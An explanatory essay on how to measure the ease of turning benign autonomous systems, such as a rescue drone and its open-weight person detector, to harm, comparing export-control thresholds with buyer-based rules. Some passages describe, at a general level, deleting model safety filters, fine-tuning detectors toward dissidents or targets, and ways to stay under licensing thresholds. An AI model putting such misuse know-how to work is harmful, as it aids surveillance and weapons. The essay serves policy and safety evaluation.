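# Measuring how easily a benign autonomous system can be turned to harm

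## What repurposing is and what would have to be measured

Repurposing means deliberately making an autonomous system built for a harmless task perform a harmful one. An autonomous system is a machine or program that, once started, senses, decides and acts on a task without step-by-step human direction. Examples include delivery robots and drones that look for lost hikers. Accidents, such as a rescue drone falling on a hiker, are not repurposing because nobody caused the harm deliberately.

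This problem is usually called "dual-use", a term with two meanings. *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (Righetti and Boulanin, 2026) reports that the US Office of Technology Assessment coined it in the 1990s to point out that the technologies behind weapons of mass destruction also had peaceful purposes. In export control it still means "both civilian and military", but elsewhere it has widened to cover anything with a good intended use and a harmful unintended one. Military use can be harmless, as when an army flies a search drone to find its own wounded, and a civilian can do harm with the same drone by flying it over his former wife's house. Repurposing belongs to the wider sense. In either sense, so many machines qualify that the label is close to useless for a decision about a particular one. A decision-maker wants to know how much it would take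 to turn that machine to harm.

Several kinds of people need that answer early. An exporter of drones has to decide whether to apply for a licence, and a licensing officer then has to decide whether the shipment may leave the country. A research funder may ask for an account of possible misuse before the work begins. Righetti and Boulanin expect roboticists to face such demands at some stage of their careers. A laboratory about to publish a trained AI model is the least able to reverse its decision, because it cannot recall copies that others have downloaded.

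### A search drone

The drone in this example is invented, but its features are all ordinary. A company sells it to mountain-rescue teams. It can fly for 45 minutes, travel beyond its operator's sight, hold steady in gusts of 25 knots (about 46 km/h) and carry 2 kg, such as a radio, a foil blanket and some water. Its thermal camera forms images from heat, so it works at night. Its autopilot, the software that keeps it level and flies it from point to point, is open-source, so anyone may read and change the code. A small AI model marks anything in the images that looks like a person, and the company lets anyone download the model's weights.

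An AI model of this sort is a long chain of arithmetic whose results depend on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. During training, a computer feeds the model examples, compares its answers with the right ones and nudges the weights to reduce the errors. A developer can keep the finished weights on its own machines and sell only the answers, which lets it watch what customers do and cut off those who abuse the model. If the developer publishes the weights instead, anyone can download, run and alter the model, which is then called an open-weight model.

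The usual way to alter a trained model is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of data. A detector that has already learned to pick out people needs far fewer pictures to learn deer than an untrained one would. *Countering Autonomous Cyber Threats* (2024) estimated that fine-tuning a large downloadable model costs a few hundred to a few thousand dollars, and that the more economical methods run on consumer hardware. A drone's person detector is much smaller than the models in that estimate. The estimate covers only the training run, not data collection or the expertise to use the data.

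### What the drone shares with a weapon

In *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) sorted the technology behind any autonomous machine into sensors, the computing that turns their data into plans, communication links, and the motors and moving parts that carry out the plans. SIPRI's examples of motors and moving parts include wheels, wings, grippers and weapons, which suggests how a benign machine might be turned to harm. Splitting the computing into recognition, navigation and decision gives six functions on which to compare machines.

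| Function | Search drone | Surveillance system | Delivery drone | Autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Thermal camera | Cameras | Cameras, satellite positioning | Cameras, radar or simpler sensors |
| Recognition | Finds a person | Finds and follows a person or vehicle | Finds the drop-off point | Matches what it senses to a target profile |
| Navigation | Flies a search pattern | Often none | Flies to an address | Reaches an area or a target, if it moves at all |
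| Decision | Which finds to report | Which sightings to flag | When to release the parcel | Whether and when to attack |
| Communication | Sends positions to rescuers | Alerts an operator | Confirms delivery | May need none once active |
| Physical action | Flies, can carry supplies | Little or none | Puts down a parcel | Applies force |

A surveillance system overlaps with a weapon in the top rows of the table, and a delivery drone does so nearer the bottom. The search drone overlaps with a weapon in almost every row. The International Committee of the Red Cross, whose definition SIPRI reproduces, counts a weapon as autonomous if it can select and attack targets without human intervention, and defines "select" as searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking. Mountain rescue involves the same tasks. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026), a study of drone swarms for disaster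 response, cites the six steps into which armed forces break an attack: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The search drone already does the finding and much of the tracking.

The search drone lacks a link from recognition to force. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, use that link to distinguish autonomous weapons from decision-support systems. An autonomous weapon has a direct path from identifying a target to engaging it, whereas a decision-support system gives its output to a human who may or may not act on it. The search drone is built like a decision-support system, since it reports a position and waits. Blanchard and Bruun add that the distinction can blur in practice, depending on how people deploy the systems. A system does not have to be sophisticated to count as an autonomous weapon.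 Some classifications include landmines, which are worse than the search drone at every function in the table except the last.

A benign system may also share a function with a harmful one without performing it well enough for the harmful use. SIPRI lists, among the things that make autonomy hard, an environment in which somebody is trying to defeat the system. A drone's detector that works well on lost hikers, who wave to be seen, may work badly on people who hide from it. The overlap in the table therefore shows where a converter could save work, but gives little indication of how much work would remain. The remaining work may also be hard to measure by examining the machine, because autonomy depends mainly on software, and SIPRI calls it a "diffuse" technology that does not lend itself to tracking or measurement.

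Diplomats have been working on the finished weapon, the far end of the comparison. At a conference in Geneva on 21 November 2026, governments agreed to start developing rules on autonomous weapons. They are to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, as ABC News reported in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), but they did not commit to making it binding. Around 100 countries had wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The convention they met under works by consensus, so any member can block a text.

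Governments will start from a definition drafted by their expert group. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) describes a lethal autonomous weapon as an integrated combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* records that even the word "identify" was contentious. In September 2026, shortly before the group adopted its final report, its chair put on record an understanding that the characterisation depends on what a system "is capable of", according to an automatic United Nations transcript. The chair added that the group had considered and not adopted proposals based on a system's intended purpose or primary function. Past use in rescue therefore doesn't exempt a search drone that somebody has armed and set to choose its own targets. An unarmed search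 drone falls outside the definition under the draft's wording because it contains no weapon, and the draft gives no way to measure how much would have to change to bring it inside.

### Four kinds of change

How far a benign system is from causing harm depends first on what has to change. The four main possibilities differ a good deal in the resources they require and in who would notice.

Sometimes only the operator changes, and the machine stays the same. Longo's example is a system developed for flood mapping that later supports border surveillance. The search drone could be repurposed this way on the day it is delivered, because it can find people on a dark hillside, and a border force or a gang that robs migrants may want to do that too. The new operator would need roughly the price of the drone and an afternoon's practice, and an engineer who inspected the drone would find nothing wrong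 with it.

Making a system find a new class of object takes more work. Someone retrains the detector, or just reinterprets what it already reports. Longo describes a system for identifying vulnerable people that is later used to pick out "suspicious" behaviour or easy targets. In *Self-Destructing Models*, Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) imagine an oppressive government adapting a language model to identify dissidents. Open weights matter most for this change, because fine-tuning requires access to the weights or to a service that offers fine-tuning.

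Adding a payload takes physical work that a download cannot replace. The drone's 2 kg allowance applies whatever the payload is, but the converter has to build or buy the payload, fit it, and get the whole system to fly and work. An added payload often comes with a new class of object to recognize, as in another of Henderson and colleagues' examples, in which someone adapts an object-recognition model so that commercial drones act as loitering munitions, weapons that circle until they find a target and then strike it.

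Someone repurposing a system may also have to remove its safeguards. A drone might have a geofence, which is software that keeps it out of forbidden airspace, and an image generator might have a filter that blanks out offensive pictures. Henderson and colleagues note that when the code is open, users can delete such a filter in a few lines. Other safeguards are trained into the model's weights, and undoing them takes further training. Some safeguards are only written rules. Boston Dynamics, which makes walking robots, forbids its customers to arm them, but a customer who breaks this rule risks only being caught.

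### Repurposing cost and latent capacity

Write S for the system, H for the harmful task and q for the standard of performance that someone wants on it. The repurposing cost, C(S, H, q), is the least money, time, skill, data and computing needed to bring S to standard q on H. Latent capacity is the same relation read the other way. Fix a budget b, and it is the best q that anyone can get out of S on H without exceeding b. If Q(S, H, r) stands for the best performance that resources r can achieve, then

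C(S, H, q) = the smallest r for which Q(S, H, r) ≥ q

L(S, H, b) = the largest Q(S, H, r) for any r within b

and L(S, H, b) reaches q exactly when C(S, H, q) is no more than b. An export official with a list of worrying capabilities will tend to ask for C. A laboratory that has a month and a fixed sum to spend on testing a model will find it more natural to ask for L.

A successful conversion sets only an upper limit on the least time and money needed. If an engineer converts the search drone in a month for $5,000, someone cleverer may do it with less. A failed attempt is weaker evidence that the drone is hard to convert than it looks, because it shows only that one person's methods did not work.

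Henderson and colleagues defined measures similar to both quantities for AI models. One is the amount of computing an adversary needs to adapt a model to a fixed level of performance. The other is the best performance the adversary can reach with a fixed number of training examples and a fixed range of methods. They compare each figure with that of a randomly initialized model to account for marginal risk, the risk a system adds beyond what people could already do with available alternatives.

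Data and computing need separate measures because adversaries lack different resources. An adversary with few examples of the harmful task gains most from a model that learns quickly from little data. One with plenty of data might succeed even with an untrained model, so a pretrained model mainly saves them computing. A single total would hide this difference. The phrase "smallest r" has the same problem, because r combines different kinds of resources. An r with more money and less skill can't be ranked against one with less money and more skill until someone decides how to weigh money against skill.

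Security certifiers set rates for combining different kinds of difficulty into one score. *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, covers devices with tamper-resistant casings. It gives an attack points for elapsed time, expertise, knowledge of the device, access to samples, equipment and window of opportunity, then adds them up. When an attack is being worked out for the first time, more than a month of labour scores five points, the same as needing experts in several fields. Hours that a machine runs unattended count for a third as much as hours of labour. These rates are conventions, and a different committee might have chosen others, but they are public, so manufacturers can dispute them.

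ENISA also separates the effort of developing an attack from the effort of repeating it, on the assumption that a different person repeats it from a written script. Anyone who estimates the effort of repurposing a system has to say which of the two they mean, because the tenth person to convert the search drone may need only the instructions that the first worked out through trial and error.

### Why no system has a single score

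The question "how dangerous is this drone?" therefore can't be answered until someone specifies the task. The search drone's repurposing cost is close to its purchase price for following people at night, but it is different for attacking them, and different again for attacking vehicles. Specifying the task also requires a value judgement, since somebody has to decide which uses count as harm. Henderson and colleagues leave that decision to the model's creators.

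Their own experiment shows that the difficulty of repurposing a model can depend far more on the wording of the task than on the model. They wanted to stop a small language model from learning to tell a person's gender from a professional biography. With the original texts, even a model that started from random weights learned to do this with over 90 per cent accuracy from ten examples, presumably because "he" and "she" revealed the answer. Pretraining could therefore hardly reduce the number of examples needed. So they replaced every pronoun with "they" or "their", which made the task hard enough to be worth blocking.

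How reliably the converted system must work matters just as much. A drone that works one time in ten may be enough for someone who wants to frighten a crowd, but useless to an army. Getting from one in ten to nine in ten might take a weekend or a year, and it is hard to predict which from the effort it took to reach one in ten.

C(S, H, q) does not include the attacker, but the attacker still has to be specified, because what someone must acquire depends on what they already have. A drone engineer already has the skill, a hobbyist has to learn it or hire it, and a state can buy whatever is missing. Henderson and colleagues specified their attacker closely, allowing 50 fine-tuning trials with freedom to vary the learning rate and several other settings, and repeating the whole search six times on different samples of data. "Expensive to repurpose" meant expensive for that attacker. Righetti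 and Boulanin take a similar view of robotics, where they think the likelihood of misuse depends mainly on the resources and methods someone needs to get hold of the work, modify it and misuse it.

Almost no one making the decision will know C(S, H, q) for every task and attacker that might matter, so they look for something they can observe. Export-control lists use technical thresholds such as range and endurance. Other export rules depend on the buyer and the intended use. Research institutions ask experts to review the work before release, and some AI laboratories try to convert the system to harmful use themselves.

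## The view that technical thresholds can identify dangerous systems

A list control is an export rule that requires a licence for any item meeting published technical thresholds. For drones, the thresholds are mostly for figures such as range, payload and flight time. These figures can serve as a proxy for how easily a drone can be turned to harm, and an official can obtain them without guessing who will buy the drone or what the buyer might think of doing with it.

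The search drone shows the appeal of a technical threshold. Anyone with the drone, a charged battery and a stopwatch can test whether it stays up for 30 minutes. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Streamlining Export Controls for Drone Exports* (2026), an interim rule from the US agency that licenses exports of civilian goods, specifies that endurance counts at sea level, in a standard atmosphere, with no wind. A company selling to rescuers in Nepal therefore can't argue that thin mountain air will shorten its flights. The company also knows the answer long before it has a customer, perhaps while it is still designing the drone. A competitor with an identical drone gets the same answer, regardless of either company's relationship with the licensing office. If an inspector's figure is wrong, the company can repeat the measurement, whereas an official's hunch about a customer is much harder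 to dispute.

### Range, payload and the trade between them

The best-known thresholds for unmanned vehicles come from the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), a group of countries that coordinate their controls on missile exports. It is an informal standard, not a treaty (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, *MTCR Fact Sheet*, 2020), so the thresholds bind an exporter only once a government has put them into its own rules. Members strictly control Category I, which covers missiles that can deliver at least 500 kg to a range of about 300 km. They have more discretion over Category II, which includes vehicles that can reach 300 km with any payload. The thresholds apply to drones as well as missiles, and the MTCR's handbook (2017) names target drones and reconnaissance drones.

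The two categories exist because weapons differ physically in how light they can be. A nuclear weapon needs a critical mass of material, which sets a minimum weight. Chemical and biological weapons have no such minimum, and the Federation of American Scientists' *MTCR Handbook Item 19* gives this as the reason for controlling long-range vehicles that carry less than 500 kg.

A manufacturer usually advertises one combination of range and payload, but the same aircraft can fly many others. According to the introduction to the MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024), as published by the Macao Government Printing Bureau, a government reviewing an export of a complete rocket or drone "will take account of the ability to trade off" range and payload.

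An invented cargo helicopter, flying without a pilot, shows what that involves. It weighs 800 kg empty and can take off at 1,500 kg, which leaves 700 kg to divide between cargo and fuel. For an aircraft that burns fuel, a standard approximation known as the Breguet equation gives

range = K × ln(mass at take-off ÷ mass at landing)

where ln is the natural logarithm and K combines the efficiency of the engine, the rotor and the airframe. Suppose K is 3,000 km. The maker advertises 600 kg of cargo with 100 kg of fuel. The helicopter then lands at 1,400 kg, and its range is 3,000 × ln(1,500 ÷ 1,400), or about 207 km. Going by the brochure, it belongs in neither category. Replace 100 kg of the cargo with fuel, though, and it lands at 1,300 kg after flying about 429 km with 500 kg aboard. That is a Category I vehicle.

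Holding the range at 300 km and solving for the payload is simpler. The landing mass is 1,500 × e^(−300 ÷ 3,000), or 1,357 kg, so the trip burns 143 kg of fuel and leaves 557 kg for cargo. A calculated payload over 500 kg puts the vehicle in Category I, regardless of its advertised specifications.

The calculation is only as accurate as its inputs. K depends on speed and height, and the tanks may not hold the extra fuel. A brochure may also quote the distance a drone can carry a parcel and still fly home, which is about half its one-way range. According to the Federation of American Scientists' text, a vehicle's inherent capability can differ a lot from its specification or intended use, and may be harder to determine for a drone than for a ballistic missile. Still, of everything in the export lists, this calculation comes closest to measuring latent capacity. It gives the best performance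 a buyer could get on almost no budget by loading the vehicle differently.

The search drone falls far short of both categories, since it would have to fly at 400 km/h to cover 300 km in its 45 minutes. But it too can trade cargo for flight time. Suppose it weighs 8 kg, including a 2 kg battery, and can fly for at most 45 minutes when empty. Replacing its 2 kg of cargo with a second battery doubles the energy on board. The power a drone needs to hover rises roughly with its weight to the power of 1.5, so at 10 kg it draws about 40 per cent more power and stays up for about 64 minutes, a gain of 19 minutes that would have mattered to an exporter in early 2026.

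### Endurance, sight and gusts

Most civilian drones fall far below the missile thresholds, and a different entry applies to them. It derives from the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which about forty governments coordinate their lists of conventional arms and of goods with both civilian and military uses. The US version is entry 9A012. In the January wording, it covers drones that are designed for controlled flight beyond the operator's "natural vision", meaning unaided eyesight with or without glasses, and that can stay up for at least an hour. Those that can stay up for between 30 minutes and an hour are covered if they are also designed to take off and fly stably in gusts of 25 knots.

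These criteria seem meant to pick out drones with military uses. A drone that its operator has to watch can't go far, and one that stays up for only ten minutes or has to wait for a calm day is of limited use to an army. But the gust test depends on what the maker "designed" the drone to do, and a maker has some freedom in deciding that. If the search drone's company rated it for 24 knots, it could argue that the drone no longer met the test, without changing the drone itself. China's version of the entry refers instead to the drone's ability to take off and fly stably in such gusts, which leaves less room for that argument and is closer to the MTCR's concept of inherent capability.

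The lists also use the phrase "specially designed" throughout. The US regulations define it in two steps, rather than by its everyday meaning of "made for this purpose". An item first qualifies if its development gave it properties peculiarly responsible for meeting the performance or function described in an entry, or if it is a part for use in a listed item. Exemptions then release many parts, including those equivalent to a part already used in ordinary uncontrolled products. For example, a bolt that fits both a military drone and a lawnmower is not specially designed for the drone.

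The phrase determines whether a whole drone counts as civilian or military. According to an August 2026 summary by the law firm Baker McKenzie, the US position is that performance alone doesn't settle whether a drone is military. A drone needs review under the stricter entry for military aircraft, 9A610, if its maker added even one feature for a military customer that a civilian product would not include. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, says this applies "regardless of significance". Suppose an army's medical service buys the search drone and asks for a marker light that is visible only through night-vision goggles. The light doesn't change the drone's range, endurance or payload, or make it any better at hurting anyone, but the company now has to consider whether it is exporting a military aircraft. An inspector couldn't answer that by measuring the drone's performance, and would need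 the design records and perhaps the correspondence with the customer. Relying on this phrase therefore makes a list less objective, which weakens the best argument for having one.

### Three rules in 2026

The United States rewrote its drone thresholds twice in 2026, with an interim rule in January and a final rule in August. The final rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) dropped the gust test and raised the endurance threshold to three hours, largely on the ground that comparable drones were on sale everywhere. China rewrote its thresholds once that year, in the Ministry of Commerce's Announcement No. 49, dated 19 October (*商务部 海关总署 中央军委装备发展部公告2026年第49号 公布优化调整无人机相关物项出口管制措施的决定*, 2026). The announcement follows the Wassenaar-derived entry closely enough to use the same number, 9A012. According to AFP's *China tightens export controls on dual-use drones* (2026), the Chinese company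 DJI has more than two-thirds of the world drone market, so the Chinese thresholds probably affect more drones than the American ones do.

| | US interim rule (January) | US final rule (August) | China's rule (October) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | 20 January 2026 | 13 August 2026 | 18 November 2026 |
| Strictest endurance tier | 1 hour or more | 3 hours or more | 3 hours or more |
| Tier below it | 30 minutes to 1 hour, with 25-knot gusts: no licence to most Wassenaar members | Under 3 hours: no licence to most destinations | 30 minutes to 3 hours, with 25-knot gusts: exporter registers each shipment |
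| Gust test | Kept | Dropped | Kept |
| Range threshold | 300 km | 300 km | 300 km |
| Aerosol tank | Over 20 litres | Over 20 litres | Over 80 litres |
| Also singled out | Engines for flight above 15,240 m; kits that make a crewed aircraft unmanned | Drones carrying certain thermal cameras, lasers, radars or navigation units | Autopilots; radio equipment that lets one ground station control more than ten aircraft |
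| Search drone, camera aside | Licence for Nepal, none for Austria | No licence for either | Registration for either |

The last row needs explaining. Before 20 January, an American company needed a licence to export the search drone anywhere except Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom, because it could fly for 45 minutes and stay steady in 25-knot gusts. From that day, the company could ship it without a licence to Austria, a Wassenaar member, but not to Nepal. The version with the second battery, which can fly for 64 minutes, would still have needed a licence for both countries. From 13 August, both versions could go to both countries without a licence. Drones that fly for less than three hours now face only anti-terrorism controls, though the bureau also kept its checks on military buyers in certain countries. Wilson Sonsini describes the anti-terrorism controls as allowing exports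 everywhere except Belarus, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Syria, Russia and the sanctioned regions of Ukraine. From 18 November, a Chinese company selling an identical drone would have to file details of each shipment and obtain an export certificate before sending it.

Nobody changed the drone over those ten months, and it remained as easy to repurpose for following people at night. The judgement about which drones were worth a licensing officer's time did change, and trade policy played a large part in that. The US rules carry out an executive order called "Unleashing American Drone Dominance". The January change was small even in administrative terms, since the bureau expected it to save about 30 licence applications a year.

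The August rule also put more drones on the list while easing the controls on most of them. Entry 9A012 used to exclude drones that could fly beyond the operator's sight but could stay up for only 20 minutes or couldn't handle gusts. It now covers every civilian drone that can fly beyond sight, most of them in the lenient tier.

Published thresholds reduce disagreement about a system, but even specialists can read the same threshold differently. DLA Piper's *Two US drone actions reshape export controls and import tariffs* (2026) describes the drones that remain under the stricter controls as those with an endurance of at least three hours "and" a range of at least 300 km. Steptoe's *Critical Updates to Certain US Export Controls for UAVs* treats these as separate tests, either of which is enough. The difference matters for a slow survey drone that circles for four hours within 100 km of its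 base. Steptoe's reading fits the bureau's abstract, which ties the national-security threshold to endurance alone.

China's lighter procedure covers complete drones in the middle tier but not autopilots, which need a licence whenever their makers specially designed them for unmanned aircraft, whatever their performance. A rescue team that orders a replacement autopilot for its search drone from China could therefore cause its supplier more paperwork than if it had ordered a second drone with an autopilot inside. The stricter rule makes some sense as a guide to repurposing, because someone can put a loose autopilot into any airframe they choose. But the search drone's autopilot runs open-source code that anyone can download, so the licence requirement delays only the circuit board.

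The claim that thresholds treat all sellers alike also needs qualifying, because the same thresholds have different consequences depending on the exporter and the destination. In China, exporters can apply for general licences only if they have a working internal compliance system, a record of such exports and fairly stable customers, which excludes newcomers. In August, Xinhua reported in *China strengthens export controls on drone-related dual-use items to US* (2026) that listed drones bound for the United States would get case-by-case review and no licence facilitation.

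Drones that fall just under a threshold are an obvious problem for any control list. In China, an exporter whose product falls outside the list but has figures close to it must report those figures to customs and mark the form "not a controlled item". If customs officers doubt the figures, they can hold the goods while they query them. This makes the threshold less abrupt, but it gives officers some discretion because the announcement doesn't define "close".

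### Twenty litres or eighty

The US and China both control drones that can fly autonomously or beyond sight and that carry a large aerosol dispenser. The rules are meant to cover vehicles that could spread a chemical or biological agent, but the same description fits a crop sprayer. The dispenser threshold is 20 litres in the US and 80 in China, so a farm drone with a 40-litre tank is covered by the US rule but not the Chinese one. If it flies for only 15 minutes per charge, it also falls outside China's endurance tiers.

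Neither the January rule nor the Chinese announcement derives its figure, though there may be good reasons for both. A lower threshold catches more potential sprayers but also restricts more farmers, and a country that sells a lot of agricultural drones has more to lose from it. Tank capacity can be measured objectively, but the limit is a policy choice, since no fact about aerosols makes 20 litres right in one country and 80 in the other. The January rule in effect treated the limit as a policy choice by letting spraying drones go to close US partners under a licence exception, as long as they couldn't deliver 500 kg to 300 km.

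### Whether the camera is enough

The search drone's thermal camera could disqualify it from the eased controls in the August rule. A drone that incorporates certain thermal imaging equipment from entry 6A003 stays under national-security controls however briefly it flies. Fox (2026), in *BIS Streamlining Export Controls for Drone Exports*, lists radars, lasers and precise gyroscopes among the other parts with this effect. The bureau's reason, as quoted by Steptoe, is that adversaries might otherwise buy "inexpensive, low-endurance drones that have high-performance, easily-removable payloads" and take the payloads out. Similarly, under the MTCR's annex, a system containing a Category I part counts as Category I itself, unless the part can't be separated, removed or duplicated.

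So the thermal camera alone can trigger control, depending on its model and partly on its frame rate. A 2024 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security places certain thermal cameras that produce no more than nine frames a second in a less strict entry, 6A993, rather than 6A003. If the search drone has one of those, the three-hour threshold applies and the drone can go to Nepal without a licence. If it has a faster camera that falls within the controlled part of 6A003, the company needs a licence for every country except Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom. That includes Austria, where the drone entry required none in January, although the camera's own entry may already have required one.

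China's October announcement does not list thermal cameras, but it refers to two parts of the drone entry, 9A012.c and 9A012.d, without reprinting them. A Chinese exporter would therefore have to check the full list before relying on the registration procedure.

The bureau's concern here is that someone might steal the camera from a cheap drone, which is a separate question from what the drone can do with the camera in place. A person on a cold hillside doesn't move much between frames, so nine frames a second may work nearly as well as thirty for finding people. Using the slower camera could exempt the search drone from licensing review while leaving it almost as good at finding migrants for a gang to rob.

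### What the airframe leaves out

The main objection to list controls as a measure of repurposing is that most of the thresholds describe the airframe and few describe autonomy. Of the six functions on which the search drone resembles a weapon, the lists cover physical action well, through range, endurance and payload. The August rule adds some sensors and navigation units, and China's adds some radio links, but the lists include almost nothing on recognition and decision. The threshold for flight beyond sight does not test autonomy, because a drone steered by a pilot over a video link meets it just as well as one that steers itself. The aerosol entries mention autonomous flight and navigation, but only as a yes-or-no condition. If the company retrained the search drone's detector to recognise vehicles, or let the drone choose for itself whom to follow, its status under all three rules would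 stay the same.

China's announcement goes further than the US rules in this direction. Its controls on technology, meaning know-how rather than finished machines, cover swarm control, navigation by matching the terrain below, and sensing and avoiding obstacles. One entry, 9E904, sets numerical thresholds for autonomy. It covers methods for people and machines to jointly operate unmanned ground vehicles where communications are poor, if the system meets all five thresholds. They include a reply to spoken or written instructions within one second, correct interpretation of at least 70 per cent of task sequences on board, and a success rate of at least 95 per cent on tasks in unknown environments.

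That last figure shows why such thresholds are rare. The announcement specifies the atmosphere, altitude and wind for measuring endurance, but not the tasks or environments for measuring success in unknown environments. A ground robot might succeed 95 times in 100 at crossing a car park it has never seen, but only 40 times in 100 on a scree slope, so an exporter who wants to stay below the threshold can test it on the slope. A regulator could write a standard course into the rule, but exporters would then know the course, and the score would be a weaker guide to performance elsewhere. Success rates of this kind lack the main advantage of endurance, which two people can measure independently and agree on.

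People who defend list controls can accept most of this and still have a good reply. The lists grew out of concern about weapons that kill very large numbers of people, and the airframe matters a great deal for those weapons. Software is easy to copy and alter, but fine-tuning won't make the search drone lift 500 kg. Carrying that weight would take 250 of them, and they still wouldn't reach 300 km. For the harmful task "deliver a heavy payload a long way", range and payload come close to directly measuring how hard the vehicle is to repurpose, because the attacker has to build or buy any lifting capacity it lacks. In Chen (2026), *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance*, the magazine editor Wang Yanan argues more broadly that drones with longer endurance and larger payloads may pose greater risks if someone diverts them from civilian use.

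The reply is strong for the MTCR's pair of figures and reasonable for the aerosol tanks. China's threshold of more than ten aircraft per ground station also makes some sense as a crude allowance for attackers who use many drones to make up for each one's small payload. The reply is much weaker for endurance, the main figure adjusted in the two US rules and the Chinese one. Flying for three hours does not increase a drone's 2 kg payload. It makes the drone better at watching and following people, which the search drone could already do when it was delivered.

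## The view that only the buyer and the use can be judged

A rescue team, a border force and a stalker could all buy the same search drone, and an official could not tell from any measurement of the drone which of them had ordered it. People who take this view conclude that officials should look at who is buying and why. Their argument also applies when repurposing takes some work. If nearly every drone on the market is easy to convert, ease of conversion does not help officials distinguish between drones, and the main remaining difference between sales is the buyer.

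### Telling military from civilian

The best support for this view comes from the history of arms control. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) examined 24 technologies that states have armed themselves with since the industrial revolution, from torpedoes to cyber weapons, to find out why rival states had managed to limit some by agreement but not others. Their explanation rests on two properties of a technology with both civilian and military uses.

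Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell whether a state is using a technology for military or civilian purposes. When it is low, a state needs closer inspections to catch a rival cheating. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When it is high, inspections reveal more secrets. For example, an inspector who visits a civilian drone factory to look for hidden armed drones also learns how many military drones the country could build in a war. When a technology is widely used and its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, catching cheating therefore requires inspections that no government wants to allow. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone".

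| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range rockets in the 1970s: limits without on-site inspections | Warships in the 1920s and 1930s: limits without on-site inspections |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear technology: limits with intrusive inspections | Drones after 2006, cyber weapons, space systems after 1970: no new limits |

They rate distinguishability as high or low based on four attributes. Physical properties are what an observer can see, such as a warship's armour. The development process matters because some weapons need special factories while others are made on civilian production lines. Doctrine and deployment cover where and how people use the technology. Conversion speed is how quickly someone could turn the civilian version into a military asset. It is the closest of the four to repurposing cost, but it measures only time.

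A technology's grade can change even when the physics stays the same. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a freeze on ballistic missiles, partly because the Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the military. By the early 1970s the missiles were in hardened silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known pads. American negotiators stopped demanding inspections, and the two sides agreed on missile limits.

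Military and civilian drones, by contrast, became harder to tell apart. Vaynman and Volpe grade drones as highly distinguishable from 1982 to 2006, when civilian drones hardly existed and a military one could be recognised by its payload, its long flights and the bases and data links it needed. A hobbyist could have fixed a crude explosive to a model aircraft, but they doubt that it would have worked well as a weapon. They date the change to 2006, when the US aviation regulator issued its first commercial drone licence. After that, many civilian and military drones looked alike, drew on the same commercial research and were used for the same tracking, patrol and delivery jobs.

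Their evidence on conversion speed is thinner. Their coding guide defines it as how fast a civilian machine could become a military one, but their main drone example is a military machine converted to civilian use. In 2006 US agencies removed the weapons and advanced sensors from the Predator, an armed military drone, so that it could be used for domestic surveillance and disaster relief. An evaluator can learn very little from this about how long it would take to arm a rescue drone, because the Predator was built to carry missiles. They also quote the scholar Marcus Schulzke, who wrote that drones can move between civilian and military roles with "comparatively few modifications", but they give no times or costs. The low grade for drones therefore rests mostly on the other three attributes.

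### From treaties to licences

Much of the trouble in the dead zone comes from letting a rival's inspectors in. A licensing officer, unlike a treaty negotiator, doesn't face that problem, because her own government can open the exporter's drone and demand the design records. Integration is therefore mostly irrelevant to her decision. Distinguishability is still a problem, and in one respect a worse one, because she has to decide before the buyer has done anything and can't observe how the drones are used, as a treaty inspector can.

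The study is also too coarse for her purposes. It gives one grade to all drones in a period, although Vaynman and Volpe accept that some high-end models remained almost exclusively military, and it doesn't grade components such as autopilots or thermal cameras. They do include agreements among exporters, such as the Missile Technology Control Regime, but warn that these are difficult tests of their theory because each covers many technologies and involves bargaining among many members. They count the regime's shrinking coverage of drones, which was down to only 7 per cent of drone systems by 2012, as strong support. But coverage could also have shrunk simply because manufacturers brought out many small drones that fell below the regime's thresholds.

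An episode in their appendix is closer to licensing, because the inspectors had nearly full access. After the First World War, the Allies had to decide which machines in Germany's roughly 7,000 factories were for general use and which were specially intended for making weapons. Many could do both. One firm, Rheinmetall, produced artillery under the guise of railway development. Inspecting the machines was not enough, so the inspectors left much of the equipment in place and made repeated surprise visits to see how the factories were using it.

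Vaynman and Volpe similarly suggest managing behaviour more and limiting capabilities less for technologies in the dead zone. They acknowledge a drawback, which is that states can respond only after the damage is done. Export officials try to avoid this by asking how goods will be used before letting them leave.

### How catch-all controls work

A catch-all control is an export rule that requires a licence for an item because of its intended use or user, even if the item is not on the control list or is otherwise free to export. Governments adopted such rules around 1990, after Libya and Iraq built weapons programmes partly from ordinary industrial goods. The American version grew out of the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative, which President George H. W. Bush announced in December 1990.

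The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021) begins with a list of items that always need authorisation. Four articles then extend the requirement to items that aren't on the list.

| Article | Unlisted items covered | Uses of concern | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Any dual-use item | Weapons of mass destruction and missiles for them; military end use in a country under an arms embargo; parts for military goods exported illegally | Authority informs the exporter, or exporter is aware; in some countries, exporter suspects |
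| 5 | Cyber-surveillance items | Internal repression; serious violations of human rights and humanitarian law | As for Article 4 |
| 9 | Whatever a member state chooses | Threats to public security, including terrorism; human rights abuses | A national measure, such as a national list |
| 10 | Items on another member state's published list | As for Article 9 | Authority informs the exporter |

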